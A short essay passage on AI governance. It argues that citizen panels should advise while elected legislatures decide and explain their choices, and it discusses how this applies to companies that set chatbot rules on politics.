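### The argument for leaving decisions to elected bodies

A more powerful panel may not be better. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad decision about AI, but not a panel member. People who declined the invitation never agreed to let the others speak for them. A panel on AI can also recommend a new AI office without considering the rest of the budget, while legislators must find the money and decide what to cut.

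These are good reasons for panels to advise and for elected bodies to decide, but elected bodies should still answer the advice. A parliament that has to explain why it rejected a recommendation keeps all its power and gives voters more information about how it used that power. Aaronson and Moreno point out that officials tend to rely on experts who often work for or are affiliated with AI suppliers, so a panel may be one of the few sources of advice with no financial interest in selling AI.

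The argument applies differently to companies, because nobody elected the staff who decide what Claude or ChatGPT will say about politics. A panel that changed the staff's rules would not override anyone's vote. If a legislature passes a law on the subject, the law should prevail over both the company and its panel. Until then, a company can reasonably consult the public, but having convened a panel is a poor reason to oppose legislation.
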